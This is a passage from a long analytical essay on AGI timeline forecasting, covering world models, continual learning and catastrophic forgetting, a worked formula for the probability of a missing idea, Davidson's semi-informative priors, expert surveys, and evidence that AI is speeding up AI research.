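Other researchers have made progress without JEPA. Danijar Hafner led the development of DeepMind's Dreamer 4, which learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing. It then practised inside that model until it could mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. Dreamer 4 learns from the pixels, and Hafner doubts that a model of the world should throw away as much detail as LeCun wants. A third approach builds on language models. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, using a network that had first learned from images and text.

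Hafner believes that Dreamer 4 already has the core of what household robots need, and that what remains is data, computing power and refinement. If he is right, the world model is no longer a missing idea, and forecasters can estimate when it will be ready much as they would for any other engineering project. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum doubts that larger world models will reproduce human understanding, which also involves reasoning about causes and about other people's minds. Results from robots so far don't settle the disagreement, because every approach has worked on some tasks and none has been as reliable as a competent person.

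Still pictures provide some evidence too. 蒋 reports Mitchell's view that language models often make mistakes about space, for example when a user asks about an uploaded map.

This fits LeCun's view that models trained mainly on text have a poor understanding of what they see. It does not show that they lack a world model, because misreading a picture is different from failing to predict what happens next. How much such mistakes matter also depends on the task. Someone asking about a photograph would hardly notice if a model misread one picture in fifty, but a robot has to see correctly thousands of times a day.

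### Learning after training

Patel long argued that progress would be slow, partly because a language model's weights stay fixed after training, however much work it does. A person who starts a new job, by contrast, gets better at it for years.

Developers keep the weights fixed partly because of catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so learning one thing can overwrite another. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other digits. By the time they had also taught it to add two, it could no longer add one.

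The mathematics is short. Let g_old be the direction in the space of weights along which error on the old task rises fastest, and g_new the same for the new task. Training on the new task moves the weights a small step against g_new, so

change in old error ≈ −(step size) × (g_old · g_new)

Learning the new task improves performance on the old one when the two directions agree (a positive product) and increases the old error when they conflict (a negative product). Ordinary training avoids this problem by shuffling the data from all tasks together, so that every step is a compromise between them. An agent that learns from experience as it happens can't do that, because its data arrives in order.

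Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks AI took a wrong turn here. This is awkward for trend forecasters, who like to quote his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argued that general methods that use more computing beat human cleverness. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they explain what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that experience must keep correcting. For the same reason, they consider it "a big mistake" to train on computer-generated data.

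Sutton says language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He also says that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and his colleagues published the algorithm in 2024 because they had found that a network trained on thousands of tasks in a row slowly loses its ability to learn new ones. Continual backprop keeps the network able to learn by regularly resetting a few of its least-used units to random values. The 2024 results don't establish that the same ideas can cure forgetting, because keeping old knowledge is a different problem. Oak Lab's goal is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. That goal doesn't include a prediction that forecasters could test about what language models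 will be unable to do in the meantime.

The big world hypothesis makes a persuasive case for the need to keep learning, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights. Developers already have several substitutes for updating the weights, and each supplies something different.

A model with a long context can use everything in it, including its own recent mistakes, without any change to its weights. But the model loses all of it when the context ends, and a context can't hold much of a working life. Someone who read 200 words a minute through a 2,000-hour working year would get through 24 million words, enough to fill a context of a million tokens (pieces of words) about 32 times.

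Memory files last longer. Frieder's agents record the rules they have confirmed, the guesses they have ruled out and any reusable scripts, then read the files when a new context begins. They scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with no weights trained on the test games. But a file contains only what the model wrote down. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its own notes and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved, which shows how much good notes can leave out. Notes also seem better suited to facts and procedures than to judgement gained through long practice, which people find hard to put into words.

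Regular retraining does change the weights and keeps a model's general knowledge fairly current, and developers can prevent forgetting by mixing old data with new. However, the new model arrives months later and is the same for every customer. It won't contain what an earlier version learned about one company's accounts, and that company probably wouldn't want its competitors to have a model that did.

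The contests allow a rough comparison between changing a model's weights and having it write things down. In 2024 and 2025, the leading entries trained their weights on each test puzzle before answering it. In 2026, entries that didn't change the weights did far better, presumably because stronger models can learn more from the information they are given. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows the same pattern for the published ARC-AGI-3 games. In May, an agent that carried learned weights from game to game scored 63.1% for $4,788. In July, an agent that wrote and tested a program for each game scored 99.0% for $400. The agents also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

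On short tasks, better models and better memory have done much of what sceptics thought would need continual learning, without anyone first solving catastrophic forgetting. But most ARC games take a person only a few minutes, while the software maintainers who easily outpaced METR's contractors had known their code for far longer. Results on grid games can't show whether an AI's notes could substitute for that familiarity.

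## Giving the missing ingredient a probability and a date

It may take years to find out whether notes can replace continual learning, but a forecaster has to give a date now. To do that, they have to judge separately how likely it is that AGI needs an undiscovered idea and how soon somebody might find it. Cotra's answers in 2020 were in effect 10% and "not this century". Anyone who disagrees can put other numbers into the same calculation.

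### The formula and an example

Let F(t) be the chance that AGI arrives by time t if no idea is missing, and let q be the chance that one is. Let h be the hazard rate of the discovery, meaning the chance per year that somebody finds the idea, given that nobody has yet. Let L be the lag, in years, between the discovery and AI that makes good use of it. If these are all independent of one another, then

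P(AGI by t) = (1 − q) × F(t) + q × F(t) × (1 − e^(−h(t − L)))

The first term covers the case where nothing is missing and the trend forecast is simply right. In the second term, two things have to happen by time t. The trend has to reach its threshold, and somebody has to have found the idea at least L years earlier. (Before L years have passed, the second term is zero.)

Here is an illustration that starts at the end of 2026, with numbers chosen for convenience. Suppose a trend forecast gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and 90% by the end of 2040. Set q at 0.5, h at 0.1 and L at one year. An idea that matters by the end of 2030 then has three years in which to turn up, and the chance of that is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. So

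P(AGI by end of 2030) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.26 ≈ 38%

By the end of 2040 the search has had thirteen useful years and a 73% chance of success, and the same sum gives 78%.

Benson-Tilsen would object that this allows for only one missing idea. Suppose there are three, each with a hazard rate of 0.1, and let x = h(t − L). The chance of having all three is 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2) if researchers must find each idea before they can start looking for the next, and (1 − e^(−x))³ if they can look for all three at once.

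| With a 50% chance that AGI needs | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ingredient | about 38% | about 78% |
| Three, found one after another | about 30% | about 51% |
| Three, sought in parallel | about 30% | about 62% |

The number of missing ingredients hardly matters for the 2030 forecast, because 30 of its 38 percentage points come from the possibility that nothing is missing, and extra ingredients can only reduce the other 8. In the 2040 forecast, 33 of the 78 points depend on a discovery, and needing three discoveries in a row removes 26 of them. The gap between needing one ingredient and needing three in a row is widest in the early 2040s and then closes, because three successive searches would have a 98% chance of finishing by 2100.

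By contrast, q affects the 2030 forecast more than the 2040 one. With one ingredient, raising q from 10% to 90% lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 from 56% to 20%, but the chance by 2040 only from 88% to 68%. Whether anything is missing therefore matters most when planning for 2030, but when planning for 2040, the number of missing ideas and how hard they are to find matter at least as much.

The forecast F must not already include an allowance for missing ideas, or the formula will count them twice. Halstead's adjusted figures therefore can't be used as F, but they can be used to work backwards to q. Halstead's adjustment for 2030 left at most a 14% chance that an idea needed for an Automated Coder would still be missing by then. With h at 0.1 and a one-year lag, that corresponds to a q of about 18% at the time of the forecast. The adjustment for 2035 corresponds to about 23%, so the two adjustments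 are roughly consistent with a single belief about missing ideas.

One year is a short lag. OpenAI had a prototype of its first reasoning model by November 2023 and released the model ten months later, but that idea needed no new hardware and worked on models the company already had. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, points out that people may only recognise a new paradigm once somebody has scaled it up, and that this may take a lot of work and investment on equipment built for something else. With a five-year lag, the probabilities in the example are 30% by 2030 and 72% by 2040.

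### A hazard rate from past failure

The hardest number to justify is h, because we can't chart progress towards an idea that nobody has had. One approach is to ask how long people have looked without success. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) does this for AGI as a whole. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who has heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI.

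The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by regarding every possible value of that chance as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

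By 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 66. The chance of AGI by 2036 came to 20%.

Davidson thinks this is much too high. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so somebody applying it in 1956 with one-year trials would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year chance is 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

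He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that is 1/N, then in the version he mostly uses, the chance on the next trial after n failures is

1 ÷ (N + n)

If the yearly chance of building AGI starts at 1 in 300, 64 years of failure reduce it only to 1 in 364, since someone who expected a long search should hardly be surprised that it has taken this long. For this reason, Davidson says the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it won't arrive soon. To justify a very low probability now, forecasters need to have expected, before anyone started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

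To choose N, he looked at several kinds of comparable project. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields set and reached, in a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out goals that were never reached. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance per year of being settled, though AI has surely raised that rate since. Inventions that transform work and society are rare enough that he thinks the yearly chance of AGI should be below 1 in 130. He calls these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle.

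What counts as a trial turned out to matter about as much. Research on AI has grown faster than research in general, so Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. He treated each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as a trial, on the view that ideas get harder to find and a field needs ever more work to make the same proportional progress. A field whose total effort grows 11% a year gets through about ten such trials a year, and one growing at 4.3%, the average for American research, gets through about four. He did the same with the computing used in the largest training run. These are his chances of AGI by 2036:

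| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Combining the three, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave him 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on Epoch AI's summary of the approach, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), rejects it entirely, arguing that research has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the result "useless". Davidson's defence is that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave a much lower chance in the early years, but after a few decades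 their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because the number of steps already completed is treated as unknown and there may be only one left. The three successive ingredients in the example above lower the probability far more because the example assumes that all three are still to come, which a forecaster should assume only with some evidence.

Davidson himself makes the more serious complaint that his method ignores how close present systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI was then so far from AGI. Today it would make them much too low. But this matters less when a forecaster applies the method to one undiscovered idea, because there is usually no visible partial progress to ignore.

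### Years or effort?

Continual learning is a good candidate to try this on because the search has a reasonable starting date. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, so the end of 2026 marks 37 years without a full solution. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 39 chance, or 2.6%, of a solution in the next year. A first-trial chance of 1 in 50, the most optimistic figure Davidson considers for AGI, gives 1.1%. Both are far below the 10% in the example. If a forecaster takes h from Laplace's rule in calendar years and changes nothing else, the chance of AGI by 2040 falls from 78% to 56%.

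Counting effort gives a very different answer. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success during the next n trials, after n failures, is about one half. So if each researcher-year is a trial, there is an even chance that somebody finds the idea in the time it takes the total effort to double. When total effort grows at a steady rate, this works out as a constant hazard rate:

h ≈ growth rate of total research effort

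The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before Davidson wrote. If total effort grows at that rate, h is roughly 0.1, as in the example.

That estimate may be too generous. It keeps Laplace's implausible optimism about the start, since it implies that the first researcher to try had an even chance of succeeding within a year. Someone who had expected the search to take about as much work as researchers have done by now would get a rate half as high. Papers about AI in general are also a poor measure of work on one problem. If nearly all the new researchers are improving language models in the usual way, counting their papers is a poor way to estimate how soon anyone will solve catastrophic forgetting, though some of them might solve it by accident.

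Effort seems a much better unit than years for estimating the chance of finding the missing idea. It would be strange to give the small group who studied forgetting in neural networks in the 1990s the same yearly chance of success as today's far larger field. A sceptic may argue that people have been trying for decades, but very little of the work was done in most of those years.

### A hazard rate from past breakthroughs

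It's simpler to count how often big ideas have arrived, and most people who argue about timelines do this informally. Their counts differ enormously because they are counting ideas of different sizes. With q at 0.5 and the other numbers as before, three counts already on the table give:

| Count | h | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation and the transformer, since 1956 | 0.029 | 32% | 59% |
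| Something as fundamental as deep learning every ten years (80,000 Hours) | 0.1 | 38% | 78% |
| A change of method every two years (Demski) | 0.5 | 53% | 90% |

The first row shows that a short list establishes little about the rate. If such ideas arrive at random at a fixed rate, two in 70 years is compatible, at the 90% level, with anything from one every 200 years to one every 11. The estimate also depends on when the count starts. Starting in 2012 because deep learning took off that year guarantees at least one success at the start, which pushes the estimated rate up.

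These are also rates for any idea of a certain size, whereas h is the rate for the idea that AGI needs. If big ideas arrive once every ten years and one in three would supply what is missing, h is 0.033 per year. Nobody knows the right fraction, and we can't determine it from the historical cases. It is probably fairly high if intelligence is general, as Patel argues, and low if minds need many separate ideas, as Benson-Tilsen believes.

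A forecaster should therefore use a range for h. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, which average 0.1. The chance of AGI by 2030 barely changes, at 37%, but the chance by 2040 drops from 78% to 70%. If h is high, somebody will probably have found the idea well before 2040, and a still higher rate would add little, but if h is low, the search may easily last past mid-century. So forecasters who use only their best guess for h will be overconfident about later dates.

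### How likely is it that an idea is missing?

Most people who want a number for q use a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% of those who answered said it was unlikely or very unlikely.

The 0.76 figure is a share of people, so using it as the probability q would be a mistake. If the doubters gave scaling a 15% chance of being enough on average and everyone else gave it 60%, the average probability that scaling isn't enough would be 74%. If the doubters gave it 35% and the others 80%, that average would be 54%. Both cases fit the published answer.

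The sample has problems too. About a fifth of respondents were students, and two-thirds worked mainly in academia. Only 19% worked mainly in corporate research, which produces most of the leading models. People who work for AI companies have their own reasons to be optimistic, though, so it isn't obvious which group to trust. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other physical agents, so the 76% probably describes only those who chose AGI.

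The biggest problem, though, is the wording. Suppose a researcher expects AGI to come from present methods plus ten years of ordinary improvements. That researcher could truthfully call success through scaling alone unlikely while putting q near zero, because a trend forecast already includes ordinary improvements. It's also unclear what counted as a current approach in early 2025, when reasoning models were a few months old.

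In the same survey, 62% of respondents said that symbolic AI would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was writing its own logical rules for unfamiliar games. Someone who gave that answer could say that the prediction came true, that it failed because engineers didn't build the rules in, or that a game on a small grid doesn't test it. A forecaster can't tell which of these the respondents would choose.

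The dates experts give depend on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. The 2022 round of the survey had put the first date at about 2060, so it moved by only 13 years during a year that included the release of ChatGPT. If a change of wording can shift the date five times as much as a year of surprising progress, nobody should rely heavily on a single question about scaling.

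In an older survey that addressed unknown ideas more directly, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, allowing multiple answers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that 32.5% picked methods "currently completely unknown". Cognitive science was the most popular choice at 47.9%, while 39.6% picked artificial neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware and 35.5% large datasets. Those last three have driven most of the progress since, yet most of the experts left each one out just as deep learning was taking off. That should reduce confidence in experts' views about which approach will work. It doesn't show that the third who picked unknown methods were wrong, partly because the transformer was unknown at the time.

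### Newer panels and a famous guess

A more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people over three years to track how their views change. They include AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In the eighth round, published in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked about AGI timelines and the factors that would enable or block AGI. Reasons are more useful than dates for estimating q, because a forecaster might predict a late date due to a missing idea, a shortage of electricity or a new law.

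The wording of this panel's questions has also caused problems. An early question made respondents choose among descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. A critic complained in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario was close to AGI. Somebody who thought a key idea was missing had no suitable option. The institute later revised its report because of a separate error, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked panelists to predict how other people would judge the outcome, which is different from giving the outcome a probability. Someone who expects a quarter of a jury to vote guilty may still be almost certain that the defendant will go free.

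Expert committees also publish verdicts without numbers. The latest edition of Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI, covered in *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), concluded in November that scaling is hitting limits. This may be evidence about the trend forecast, F, rather than evidence for a high q. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, separates two questions that people often confuse: whether scaling will keep producing gains, and whether those gains will ever add up to general intelligence. If scaling slows because chips and electricity are scarce, the trend forecast moves later and q stays the same. Forecasters should raise q only if they have reason to think the gains won't add up to AGI.

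Yudkowsky offered a different kind of estimate in a TED talk, guessing that superintelligence would come after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". This has the advantage of saying how big the ideas are and how many might be missing. It does so by replacing q with a probability for each possible number of missing ideas:

P(AGI by t) = F(t) × (w₀ + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …)

Here w₀ is the chance that no idea is missing, and w₁ is the chance that exactly one is. G₁ and G₂ are the chances that, in time, researchers have found one idea or two ideas one after the other. Yudkowsky didn't say how likely zero, one or two missing ideas were. Giving each a third makes q about 67%. With h at 0.1 for each idea and the same trend forecast as before, the chance of AGI is 26% by 2030 and 63% by 2040, if we treat his guess as being about AGI. The even split is arbitrary and his guess is only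 one person's, but it is closer to what a forecaster needs than several hundred people's answers on whether scaling is enough.

None of these sources can justify a precise q, and q also has to be for the same milestone as the forecast. The survey questions are mostly about something like AI that can do every job, so they tend to be a poor guide to forecasts that need only an Automated Coder.

### When the numbers depend on one another

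The trend, the need for an idea and the search for it are almost certainly related, though the simple formula treats them as unrelated. The most important connection is probably between q and F. If intelligence is easier to build than people think, the trend will reach its threshold early and no idea will be missing. If it is harder, the trend will probably reach the threshold late and an idea will probably be missing.

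Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, with q at 0.2 and F for 2030 at 0.9, or hard, with q at 0.8 and F at 0.3. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6, as in the example. But the chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 38% to 44%, because most of the early arrivals happen in the easy world, where an idea is rarely needed. A forecaster who multiplies the averages will therefore underestimate the chance of AGI by 2030.

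The discovery may also depend on the trend. Growth in computing makes ideas easier to test, and reasoning models became possible only when base models were good enough. In the extreme case, where a fast trend always comes with an early discovery, the chance that both have happened is the smaller of the two probabilities instead of their product. The example then gives 43% by 2030 and 81% by 2040, only about five points more than multiplying them. The connection could also be negative. Chollet's complaint about OpenAI was that the success of language models drew researchers away from everything else, which would lower h when the trend looks best. AI that does research could raise h by much more than any of these effects would change it.

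The lag between finding the missing idea and seeing its effects probably shrinks the longer the search takes. Kokotajlo expects that if AGI arrives late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then and progress will be extremely fast once it starts. An idea found in 2038 might then take effect within months, whereas a lack of hardware would have delayed the same idea in 2027.

Finally, the formula uses the same F whether or not an idea is missing, as though AI progress would continue on the old trend once somebody found the idea. *From AGI to ASI* argues that nobody can predict how much computing or data a new paradigm will need, which makes forecasts beyond it "quite vacuous". That goes too far, since time horizons rose faster after reasoning models arrived. But reasoning models built on existing methods, and an agent that had to learn from years of its own experience,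 as Sutton wants, might benefit much less from a bigger data centre.

To account for this, a forecaster can use a separate forecast, F₂, in the second term. If the new methods had only a 60% chance of reaching AGI by 2040 even after the idea was found, the example's 78% would fall to 67%. If they needed far less computing than current methods, so that F₂ for 2030 was 90%, the chance of AGI by 2030 would rise from 38% to 42%.

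## Whether the ingredient can be bypassed or found by AI itself

A forecaster can think an idea is probably missing and still expect AGI soon. AI might achieve the same result without the idea, by some cruder means, which is a reason to lower q, the chance that AGI needs an undiscovered idea. Or AI might discover the idea on its own, which is a reason to raise h, the yearly chance of discovery, above what the history of human research suggests.

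### A trillion times more computing

Computing power is the crudest substitute for a missing idea. In a 2021 essay, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), Kokotajlo asked what researchers could have built with the methods they already had if computing had suddenly become a trillion times more plentiful in 2020. The largest training run would have grown from about 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵.

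Kokotajlo sketched five projects that need no new theory of intelligence, and he thought it very likely that at least one would produce transformative AI. Developers could train a network as large as a human brain on a huge collection of video games, or set many copies of an enormous GPT model to work together on large tasks. They could also rerun evolution with artificial creatures, search through engineering designs in very detailed simulations, or scan a brain and use trial and error to fill in whatever the scan missed.

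The exercise makes sceptics specify their claim. Those who expect all five projects to fail think the missing idea is strictly necessary, while those who expect one to work think it only saves computing and must estimate how much. If someone gives an 80% chance that twelve extra orders of magnitude of computing would be enough, and spreads that probability evenly over the twelve, there is a 40% chance that the first six would be enough. They would need a special reason to put nearly all of the probability at the far end.

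Developers have increased their computing about fivefold a year since 2020, for a total of about four orders of magnitude. At that rate the total would reach seven by 2030, when 80,000 Hours expects limits to set in. The remaining five could then take decades. These projects also need suitable training environments, which more computing can't supply. Training on video games teaches a network to play video games, so somebody would have to build a simulation that teaches it to run a hospital.

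### Copies, notes and retraining

Kokotajlo made a narrower argument in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update. He wouldn't have been very surprised if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to human level in continual learning, or in learning from little data. But he thought companies might work around both weaknesses well enough to automate AI research.

A company could make up for its AI systems' need for so much data by having them learn from all its deployed agents at once. It could make up for weak continual learning by giving agents very large file systems to manage, updating their weights regularly, and quickly building new training environments for whatever they do badly. Kokotajlo found it quite plausible that much larger versions of 2025's systems, trained on longer and far more varied tasks, could then do all or almost all of AI research. He expected the missing ideas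 to follow soon afterwards, so the workarounds would be needed only until then.

If an AI needs k times as much experience as a person to learn something, n copies that pool their experience will learn it n ÷ k times as fast as one person. AlphaStar needed at least 2,500 times as much play as a human professional. At a ratio of 2,500, 25,000 copies would still learn ten times as fast as one person.

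This only works if the copies face similar problems and the lessons appear quickly. Ten thousand agents that each work for a day together gather 27 years of experience, but none sees how a decision turned out a year later.

At least one company already retrains a model frequently. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, who works on training models, described the practice in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese-language account of the conversation, O'Neill said that every five hours the coding company Cursor tests the latest version of its model Composer on internal benchmarks, releases it if it has improved and discards it if it hasn't.

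O'Neill said that repeated small updates for a single company are much harder. After hundreds of them, a model starts to lose general abilities, at least when engineers train it to imitate good examples or a stronger model. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so the model forgets less but also learns little that is new. Millidge added that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, and developers have to start again with a new one.

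All three expected the gap between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day, and eventually an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. If they are right, the delay between an experience and its effect on the weights will keep getting shorter, and forecasters may never see anyone announce the missing idea.

### Where nobody can check the result

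All these workarounds depend on knowing what went well. Cursor can discard a bad update because it has a benchmark, and pooling experience helps little if nobody can tell which agents succeeded. In much ordinary work, whether something went well only becomes clear much later or is a matter of opinion.

Even when a task's results can be checked, it may not be worth building training for it. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a biologist whose job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that classifying images is a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel sided with the biologist, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has some other small task the next day. Nobody would build a separate training process for each task, and people are useful partly because they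 don't need one.

Millidge gave a version of this worry when Patel asked why the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. In that scenario, AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a stubborn gap remains between those and real work. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already improves models at some tasks they weren't trained on.

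*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, separates data shortages into three kinds. A company might need more data of the kind it already has, better examples of the same skills, or data about skills its present data doesn't cover. More agents help with quantity, and reliable checking helps with quality. For skills the data doesn't cover, agents have to do the work, badly at first, where they are allowed to. Forethought concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

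AI research is well suited to workarounds. It is concentrated in a few companies, which can afford custom training for every part of the job and can measure many of the results. A laboratory technician's job has none of these advantages. So a forecaster should lower q much more for an Automated Coder than for AI that does every job.

In the worked example, where q is 50%, the chance of AGI is 38% by the end of 2030 and 78% by the end of 2040. If there is a 40% chance that workarounds could replace the missing idea, q would fall to 30% and the forecasts would rise to 47% and 83%.

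### Patel's change of mind

Patel has kept the same diagnosis while moving the forecast date a long way. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning a huge bottleneck. The essay drew on about a hundred hours of trying to get language models to help produce Patel's podcast. The models did many small tasks passably but never got better at them, while a human editor learns what the audience likes and improves for months.

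Patel compared using such a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes a summary in which Patel argues that AI has spread slowly because LLMs lack fundamental abilities, which makes it "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of" them. People who expected AI to transform the economy quickly often blamed cautious managers instead. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

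*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shared Patel's view of the difficulty. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that summer that his company had some evidence the problem was easier than it looked.

In December 2025 Patel added an argument based on companies' spending. They were paying an industry of suppliers to build environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If an AI that learned like a person were close, it could pick up such skills at work, and most of this spending would be pointless. This is a good argument against expecting human-like learning soon, but it doesn't settle whether teaching models skill by skill could produce an AI good enough at research to invent human-like learning.

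That possibility changed Patel's forecast. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His main reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. He also cited signs that AI companies were already relying on their own models. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most increased their daily use from about $1,000 at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

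These figures measure how much AI the companies use. A researcher might spend seven times as much on agents and get far less than seven times as much done.

Eleven days later, Patel said that current AI was still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but couldn't replace his video editor, a complaint he had also made in 2025. But GPT-6 was also far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he expected automated researchers to make that much progress again in a single year. He thought the missing abilities would arrive as part of that progress.

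### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel's forecast depends on AI research being similar enough to mathematics for the same methods to work. In both, a persistent AI that knows every neighbouring field can find combinations that people overlooked. Ord objected that AI proves things without asking powerful questions or opening new fields.

Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, which has different goals from mathematics. Mathematicians care about a conjecture largely because the attempt to prove it may lead to new concepts. Inventing group theory mattered more than settling any one question with it. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. Working through thousands of small conjectures would add little to mathematics, but the equivalent in AI research could be very valuable.

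He is probably right about most of what AI companies do, but it's less clear that he is right about the missing idea. O'Neill separates research that optimises a known target from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the target beforehand. One example is Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to train a network to predict the next word of a huge amount of text, while DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. Trying to improve game scores would not have led anyone to that decision.

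Cindy Wu, replying to Patel online, argued that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Wu thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can improve on without cheating, so a company that automates only the climbing would have automated the easier part.

Patel answered that good measures already exist. The simplest is pretraining loss. He also proposed giving an AI only texts written before 1700 and seeing how quickly it works out general relativity. His study with Han had found that the gains from training data came mainly from better filtering. Later improvements also came from computer-generated text. AI researchers can both filter and generate text without expertise in other subjects.

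Loss is a weak answer to Wu, though. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so an automated researcher told to reduce it would have had no reason to invent reasoning models. The test with old texts is much better, but nobody could run it thousands of times a day to guide a search. Measures for recognizing an important advance afterwards are easier to find than measures for guiding a search towards one.

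Checking a result also takes more compute in AI research. A computer can verify a proof with little compute, but the only sure test of a training method is to train a large model with it. Small tests can mislead. For example, training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason would probably have failed, so an automated researcher working at that scale in 2019 might have rejected the idea.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

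The most detailed evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

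The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of abilities. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues inferred.

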